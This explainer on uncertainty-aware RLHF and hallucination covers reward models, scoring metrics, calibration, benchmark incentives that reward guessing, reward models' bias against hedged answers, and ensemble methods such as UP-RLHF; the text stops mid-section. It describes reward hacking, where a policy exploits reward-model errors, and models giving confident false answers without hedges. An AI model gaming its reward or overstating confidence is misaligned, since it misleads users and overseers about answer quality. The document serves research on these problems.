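# Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning from human feedback and whether it reduces hallucination

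## What are RLHF, hallucination and uncertainty?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Uncertainty-aware RLHF adds an estimate of how reliable those scores are, or how reliable the language model's own answers are. Some researchers expect this to reduce hallucination, which occurs when a model presents as fact a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the source the user supplied.

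### How the training works

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Human feedback in the narrower sense begins after this stage.

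Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the best-known early case, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a language model with its last layer removed and an output of one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

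$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. If both answers have the same score, the probability that the rater prefers $y_w$ is 50%. It rises to 73% if $y_w$ scores one point higher and to 95% if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves them unchanged. A score therefore has no meaning on its own as a grade for truth or quality.

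In the last step the language model becomes the "policy", a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ over responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise expected reward minus beta times a KL divergence:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from this copy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, averaged over the policy's own responses. Beta sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues included the KL penalty to limit reward hacking, in which the policy gains a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors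 without improving its answers.

The objective has an exact solution, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher, the best policy makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely as the other when beta is 1, and about 148 times as likely when beta is 0.2. A one-point mistake by the reward model has the same effect as a one-point difference in quality, which is why researchers want to know when the scores are unreliable. The objective rewards truth only to the extent that the raters' choices reflected it.

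Most RLHF training uses one of two algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, samples responses, scores them, and makes a response more likely if it scored higher than a separate network, the critic, predicted. PPO also clips each update to limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) dispenses with the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and turns each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage":

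$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $s$ its standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an example with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8.0 to a good short answer and 20.0 to a padded one full of buzzwords. The group mean is 9.0, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, and the update pushes the policy the wrong way. The comparison is also purely internal to the group. If all the sampled answers are false but their scores differ, the highest-scoring falsehood still becomes more likely.

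Developers usually repeat this sequence. In production, they keep updating the preference data and the reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### What counts as a hallucination

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking three popular chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it did not know.

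These are errors about the world. A summary that adds a detail missing from the original document makes a different kind of error, even if the detail is true. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calls the first kind factuality errors and the second kind faithfulness errors. Usage is not settled, though. The benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) treats hallucination and factuality as separate concepts, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains such a split by arguing that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while hallucination can be judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use.

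How hallucination is defined affects how results should be read. Ouyang and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3 on "closed-domain" tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the input. These figures don't prove that RLHF halves false statements in general, and they are a poor guide to how often the model invents facts such as a person's birthday.

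### Why one number cannot measure it

When asked a short question with one right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy (correct out of all) | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate (wrong out of all) | 50% | 20% |
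| Precision (correct out of answered) | 44% | 67% |
| Wrong out of all not correct | 83% | 33% |

The models have the same accuracy, although A gives users 30 more false answers. The error rate shows this difference, but a model can get an error rate of zero by refusing every question. A model can also get 100% precision by answering five easy questions correctly and declining the other 95.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) call the figure in the last row of the table the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues use the same name for the share of wrong answers among all questions. Model A's hallucination rate is therefore 83% by the first definition and 50% by the second, so readers have to check the denominator before comparing figures across papers.

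Real models show the same pattern. On the 6,000 questions that Jackson and colleagues put to them, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39% of all questions wrongly, and GPT-5 about 49%. On the October 2026 revision of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model led on each measure: Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon on hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon on a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones (54 on a scale from −100 to 100).

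Combining these measures into a single score involves a judgement about how serious an error is. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and combined accuracy and precision into an F-score, their harmonic mean. They noted that a model whose performance is below 50% can raise its score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer removes this incentive, but someone has to choose the penalty, which should be larger for questions about drug doses than for a pub quiz.

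Published hallucination rates can also change without any change in the model. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed the model's rate as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the model's predecessor from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said the changes were fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of available performance.

Long answers need another approach because one biography may contain 40 claims, most of them true. FActScore, introduced by Sewon Min and colleagues in 2023, splits a long answer into single claims, checks each against a reference such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the reference supports. If the reference supports 32 of the 40 claims, the score is 80%. A vaguer biography with 9 of 10 claims supported scores 90% but gives the reader much less information, so the number of claims should be reported with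 the score.

HalluHard, a benchmark from Swiss and German researchers, checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, but unsupported content was still at 29.5%, down from 83.9%. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions also does well on long answers, and much of the evidence on uncertainty-aware training comes from short answers.

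### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster: on the days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

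$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. Say a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. The first bin has a gap of 20 points and the second none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12.

Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, then grouped the results into 15 bins. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but the models consistently overstated their accuracy. The team also asked a model the same question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as a measure of confidence, which doesn't require the model to report its own confidence.

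A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still give many false answers. If it is right on 40 questions out of 100 and attaches 40% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero, but 60 of its answers are wrong. The confidence figure helps only if a reader checks the doubtful answers or a rule makes the model abstain below some confidence threshold.

### Uncertain about what?

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation, which more data cannot remove. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) explains that for reward models, the aleatoric part is the variation in human preferences and the epistemic part is the model's lack of knowledge. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another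 only 72.6% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would often fail to predict an individual rater's choice.

Lou and colleagues concede that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice. The Bradley-Terry formula does not separate them, since it returns 50% for a pair of answers on which people split evenly and may also return 50% for a pair unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Hahami and colleagues go further, arguing that an ordinary reward model with a single score provides no uncertainty estimate. Many methods therefore train an ensemble of several reward models and use their disagreement as the estimate.

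Another distinction, between reward uncertainty and factual uncertainty, matters more for hallucination. Reward uncertainty is uncertainty in the score the reward model gives an answer, while factual uncertainty is the policy's uncertainty about whether the answer it has written is true.

A reward model's uncertainty about a score can differ from the policy's uncertainty about a fact. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of an obscure county judge, and the policy guesses, giving a dozen different dates in twenty attempts. Each reply is still one clear, polite sentence of the sort that raters have often preferred, so every reward model in an ensemble may give it much the same high score. The reverse can happen when the policy puts a fact it reliably gets right into a sonnet. If the reward model was trained on few sonnets, its score is uncertain.

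A method that penalises only reward uncertainty will therefore not detect that the judge's birthday was guessed, unless the reward models disagree more about guessed answers than about known ones. They might, because reward models start out as language models and carry some factual knowledge. Lou and colleagues give an example of an incorrect answer on which the reward models in their ensemble disagree widely, but one example does not establish how often this happens.

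### Human preference and verifiable reward

Much of the recent work on training models to be less confidently wrong uses verifiable rewards instead of human preferences. A program or a grading model compares each answer with a known correct one and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO works with either kind of reward, so the difference is easy to overlook.

Using an answer key leaves no learned preference model to exploit and removes most of the reward uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from mistakes in the key and in matching answers to it. Wei and colleagues estimate SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a strict text match can reject a valid answer because the list of accepted wordings omits it. More important, the training process can use the key to identify false answers, which a human rater cannot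 do without looking up the judge's birthday.

Results with verifiable rewards therefore apply only partly to RLHF. They can show that a policy can learn when to withhold an answer if its errors are reliably marked, but not that ordinary raters would mark the same errors or that the policy would do the same on requests without an answer key. Such requests were the majority in InstructGPT's data, where open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, compared with about 15% for question answering.

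## Why can ordinary RLHF encourage confident false answers?

Two separate pressures push a language model towards confident false answers after pretraining. The first can arise wherever developers train or test a model against an answer key. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, a guess can gain points but never lose any. The second comes from RLHF itself. People tend to rate hedged answers lower, and reward models learn to do the same. Both pressures do harm mainly because pretrained models make mistakes.

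### How pretraining produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training text contained none. They compare writing with a simpler task, which is to look at a plausible statement and decide whether it is valid. Call the set of valid statements $V$ and the set of plausible errors $E$. Half the test cases for the simpler task are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are random draws from $E$. Any language model can do this task if one labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The central result is a lower bound on how often the model writes something false:

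$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is how often it fails the "is it valid?" test. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model with their total probability under the training distribution.

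The bound follows from the two mistakes a classifier can make. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$ and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, some of the training distribution lies below that threshold, and a calibrated model must put about the same weight there. Valid statements below the threshold can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of that weight, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest falls on errors. The factor of two appears because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test cases.

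The bound is substantial for facts such as birthdays. For each person there are 364 wrong dates, one right one and the option of "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is below 1%. No pattern links names to birthdays, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't classify dates as right or wrong. The paper estimates how often this happens with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The full theorem subtracts some correction terms. With perfect calibration, these lower the guaranteed minimum to about 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for one million.

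Missing facts are only one source of error. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time, although the question requires no knowledge beyond the word itself. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat common errors in their training text, such as popular misconceptions.

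Even so, a finished chatbot need not hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$, since its output would look nothing like the training text, but it could still be perfectly accurate about its own confidence. Kalai and Vempala (2023) noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that post-training lowers hallucination rates but worsens calibration in the $\delta$ sense. A loss of this kind of calibration after RLHF is therefore not a fault in itself. The remaining question is why later training so often leaves the guesses in place.

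### Grading that pays for guesses

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, answering earns $p$ points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero. Answering is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, even when the model is guessing a birthday with one chance in 365 of being right. Kalai and colleagues call this binary grading and found it in nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric may place an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

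OpenAI concedes in its 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations act through developers, who choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind and so will be reluctant to adopt a change that makes a model abstain more if it lowers accuracy.

The post illustrates the conflict with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions:

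| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave about 2,100 fewer false answers than o4-mini and lost fewer than 90 correct ones, yet it would rank below o4-mini on a leaderboard sorted by accuracy. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini. The comparison illustrates the problem with scoring by accuracy alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any training method, because the models come from different generations and differ in many ways.

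Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 without changing the models themselves. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this reduced both errors and accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers then stated a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. With a penalty of three or nine points per wrong answer, all four models without the safeguard still guessed so often that their scores were negative, and they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

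This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that it explains how deployed models behave. Nobody has shown what developers would have built under different scoring, and OpenAI still released the model that came second on accuracy.

The same arithmetic applies more directly when binary grading is the training reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A rule-based check gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the known solution and 0 otherwise. Refusals also received 0, even though every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The training used no human preferences or learned reward model.

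The team tested the models on unanswerable questions. One set consisted of mathematics problems from which a language model had removed or blurred a necessary fact, and the researchers checked the 246 test items by hand. Another, SelfAware, contains 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Refusal rates fell after training for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of human-written unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most rates after training were at or below 2%, and the highest was 16%.

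This result closely fits the grading argument. The models stopped refusing during training that sometimes rewarded attempts but never refusals. The remedy also supports the argument. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 81% on the word problems and from 1% to 94% on SelfAware. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by five points or less, though by up to ten on one small competition set. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the refusal rate on the unanswerable mathematics barely changed until such problems made up 30% of the training set.

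Shi and colleagues may be too generous in reading the SelfAware result as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. All the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse almost any factual question would have earned the same high score on SelfAware. The study also concerns questions that nobody can answer, which are a different problem from questions whose answers the model does not know.

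Training with verifiable rewards does not always produce this habit, either. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined questions more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know an answer. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model in the same line, declined only 1% of SimpleQA questions. Whether the habit develops seems to depend heavily on the details of the reward and the training questions, which OpenAI has not published.

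### The preference for unhedged answers

In RLHF, the score of an abstention such as "I don't know", or a hedge such as "I think it was 1809", depends on how often raters chose such answers over the alternatives. No rule gives abstentions zero points. Raters who could check every fact would presumably reward a warranted hedge, but most cannot, so they have to judge partly by how an answer sounds.

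*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty ("I'm sure") and doubt ("perhaps") in the chosen and rejected answers of preference datasets. Raters marked down expressions of doubt, but they did not favour added certainty and chose plain wording slightly more often than emphatic wording. The study also found that models trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt, while base models and models with only instruction tuning did the opposite.

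People also judge a hedged statement to be less likely to be true, even when it is true. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working on a joint task rated how correct their partner's statements were on a scale from 0 to 100. Correct statements scored about 82 without a hedge and 59 when the system hedged them by mistake. When the researchers placed hedges only on wrong statements, people accepted those statements 34% of the time instead of 59%, and accepted correct ones about as often as before. The size of the effect may differ when people compare answers to train a reward model.

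Reward models show the same tendency more uniformly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to an answer and "Confidence: 2" to an identical copy, with a prompt that explained the scale. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was bad and the preference made no sense. When the researchers gave the bad answer in each pair a high number and the good answer a low one, the models chose the bad answer far more often than before.

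An answer that ends with a number is unusual input for a reward model, since few training examples contain one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) later tested ordinary wording, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions with known answers. A sensible ranking would put direct correct answers first, then hedged correct ones, then hedged wrong ones, and direct wrong ones last. All five reward models tested, several of them near the top of the public rankings, scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

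Fein and colleagues then took the reward models' internal activations and subtracted the single direction that separated hedged from direct wording. The bias shrank, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models scored direct wording higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they ranked them incorrectly. These reward models therefore contain some information about which answers are true, which the bias against hedging had hidden. The team did not train any policies with the corrected scores, and it tested mainly questions with checkable answers.

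The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives a rough idea of how much such a bias could change a policy. Suppose the reward model scores a hedged answer half a point below the same answer without the hedge, whether or not the answer is true, and beta is 0.2. Training then divides the odds of hedging by $e^{0.5/0.2}$, or about 12. If the reference policy hedged 60% of the time on a question where its uncertainty was high and 20% of the time on one where it was low, the best policy would hedge 11% and 2% of the time. A hedge would still be a useful warning, but 89% of the answers to the high-uncertainty question would not have one.

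This calculation assumes that the policy reaches the optimum, but real training runs stop well short of it. Direct comparisons of models before and after RLHF give mixed results. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on a commonsense quiz, and found that the ratings covered a broad range before RLHF and clustered near the top afterwards. They describe standard PPO as worsening calibration, but their table only partly supports this. For Mistral-7B answering directly, the expected calibration error rose on five of six datasets, by less than two points each time. For Llama3-8B, it fell in nine of twelve comparisons.

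The Llama3-8B results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, suggest why. With step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and lowered the calibration error from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence should equal the sum of these two figures, or about 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. Its confidence had almost no room to rise, so its calibration improved because more of its answers were right, while it still expressed near-certainty in its wrong answers.

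A more recent paper, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), describes a deliberate attempt to cause miscalibration. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, meaning to agree with users even when they are mistaken. The reward came from a rule instead of human preferences. The model received +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it, +0.2 for hedging, and up to +0.5 for words that express certainty. After 750 training steps, Sahoo tested the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and compared it with the original model and with a copy fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

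The results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The expected calibration error was 0.103 for the sycophantic model, 0.097 for the original and 0.099 for the trivia model, and neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and 0.41). Accuracy hardly changed. After a standard statistical correction, the sycophantic model was better calibrated than the original, with an error of 0.042 against 0.060. Sahoo points out that the model resisted the training from the start, correcting the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The test measured confidence from the probabilities of the options A to D, so it could have missed a change in how confidently the model writes.

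There is therefore strong evidence of a bias in reward models, but less evidence that it makes policies noticeably worse. The best-supported conclusion seems to be that RLHF makes models less likely to express doubt. RLHF has a better record on how often models are wrong.

### Where RLHF has improved truthfulness

Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucination, in particular conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues likewise reported that invented details fell by half in InstructGPT. Leng and colleagues found some modest gains with standard PPO. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, it raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 41.1% to 46.5% and Mistral-7B's from 57.0% to 58.3% when the models answered directly. Llama3-8B's TruthfulQA accuracy slipped from 41.7% to 41.1% when it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy on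 SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 87.3% to 91.1% with direct answers.

Whether raters can detect an error may explain both these successes and the failures. A rater knows that the claim that the Moon landing was staged is false, and a rater with the source document can see that a summary contains an invented detail. Their preferences then contain information about truth, which the model learns through RLHF. But the rater has no such way to check the obscure judge's birthday. RLHF would probably remove errors that raters notice and leave the others in place, or even make them more convincing. This explanation fits the results, though none of these experiments tested it by varying what raters could check.

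### Error and abstention rates of deployed models

Current models still give many false answers without warning. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and one without the key reference, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions and got 39.1% of those answers wrong. When the reference was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest as if nothing were missing, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong.

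The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. They hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but a hedge was only a weak sign of error, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong compared with 40% of unhedged ones. The models hedged wrong answers to the incomplete questions hardly more often than wrong answers to the complete ones. The study measured finished models, so it can't show whether RLHF, benchmark grading or something else produced this pattern.

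Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have varied widely among leading commercial models. The blog Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% (the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct). This means GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had hallucination rates of 36% and 50%.

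Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% on the October 2026 revision of the benchmark means that it gave false answers to at most 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. An exact comparison with GPT-5.5 is unreliable because the benchmark was revised. Still, the differences between these models are large, and all of them went through extensive post-training, so such training does not inevitably produce confident guessing.

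It is much harder to know what produced the improvement. Between model generations, a developer may change the pretraining data, model size, rater instructions, the mix of preference and verifiable rewards, and the amount of reasoning before an answer. Developers seldom disclose enough to credit any one change. OpenAI, for instance, reported that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning, but its post did not separate the contributions of the training methods. The drop from 75% to 26% wrong answers between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini could reflect a new reward for abstaining, better preference data or something else. To tell whether uncertainty estimates help, we need controlled experiments that change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed.

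## How can a reward model report its own uncertainty?

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, with no measure of how reliable that score is. Some researchers use the gap between two answers' scores as a substitute, but a small gap can mean either that raters disagreed or that the model had too little data, and a large gap on an unfamiliar answer may be an accident of training. The usual labels also leave out the annotator's confidence. As Hahami and colleagues point out, an annotator who is 51% sure that one answer is better gives the same label as one who is 99% sure. Training on the stated confidence, with a loss such as the Brier score (the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome), would keep that information.

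This would improve the predicted preferences but not show where the reward model lacks data. Uncertainty-aware reward models therefore produce a second number, $u(x,y)$, alongside the score.

### Ensembles

The most common method trains several reward models on the same comparisons and measures how much their scores differ. The models start from different random values, and some teams also give each one a different sample of the data. With $K$ models, the ensemble's score and its variance are

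$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2$$

Some methods use the variance $s^2$ as the uncertainty, and others use its square root, the standard deviation. Close to the training data, the models all have to fit the same comparisons, so they give similar scores. Far from the training data, little constrains the scores, so random differences between the models make them diverge. The variance therefore mainly captures epistemic uncertainty. If raters split evenly over two similar answers, every model learns a score gap near zero, so the gap varies little between models even though the raters disagree.

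The models' scores need a common scale before anyone compares them. Suppose one model gives two answers scores of 2 and 3, and another gives them 12 and 13. Both models predict a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the second answer, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Yet the standard deviation across the models is 7.1 for each answer, which looks like severe disagreement. Subtracting each model's average turns both pairs of scores into −0.5 and +0.5, which removes the disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, builds this into training with a penalty on $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$, which pulls the average of the two scores towards zero. The researchers describe this step as crucial and often overlooked.

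A small ensemble also gives a noisy estimate of uncertainty. For scores that follow a bell curve, Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the variance estimate at $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ models, or about 71% for five. By the same formula, it is 100% for three models and 32% for twenty. The uncertainty estimate for a single answer may therefore be far off even if the average over many answers is about right.

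More models would help, but each one needs its own training, takes up memory and has to score every answer during reinforcement learning. A design that needs less compute and memory gives one language model several small output layers, or heads. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter model with three separate models of that size. They used the lowest of the three scores as the reward and judged the resulting policies with a larger reward model. The two designs performed about equally, but the shared one needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

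It is less clear whether the heads' disagreement is a good guide to error. Ahmed and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which such an ensemble improved calibration on summarisation, but its disagreement was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. Heads on a shared model work from the same internal representation, so they can share its mistakes.

### UP-RLHF and the LoRA ensemble

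Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between separate models and separate heads. It freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction $BA$, giving $W = W_0 + BA$, where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r=16$, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. An ensemble can store one copy of the frozen model and a separate set of corrections, called an adapter, for each member. This mostly saves memory, since every adapter still has to score every answer.

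Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates. They suspected that adapters on the same frozen model end up too similar. Their method, UP-RLHF, adds a term to the reward model's training that pushes the adapters apart. It stacks the $A$ matrices of all the adapters into one tall matrix. If the adapters are copies of one another, the stack has no more independent rows than a single adapter. Counting independent rows gives the matrix's rank, which is very hard to maximise directly, so the team maximised a substitute:

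$$\lambda\,\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert A\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix stretches space in each independent direction. The Frobenius norm $\lVert A\rVert_F$ measures the overall size of the entries, and dividing by it ensures that scaling up the adapters doesn't raise the term. For two adapters with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are $(1,0)$ and 1.41 if the rows are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

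This makes the weights differ but does not guarantee useful differences in the scores. UP-RLHF applies its ranking loss to the adapters' average score, so no single adapter has to rank the pairs correctly. Some of the adapters' disagreement could therefore be arbitrary.

During reinforcement learning, the policy receives the average score minus a penalty:

$$r^*(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \beta_2\big(u(x,y)-\bar u\big)$$

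Here $u$ is the standard deviation across adapters, $\bar u$ is its average over the samples seen so far, and $\beta_2$ is the strength of the penalty. An answer with average uncertainty keeps its score, and a more uncertain one has its score reduced. The KL penalty remains as a separate term, which Zhai and colleagues argue is too weak on its own. If a bad answer is half as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, the logarithm of that ratio is negative, so the KL term gives the answer a small bonus instead of a penalty.

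The team first tested the reward models on held-out comparisons, with five adapters in each ensemble:

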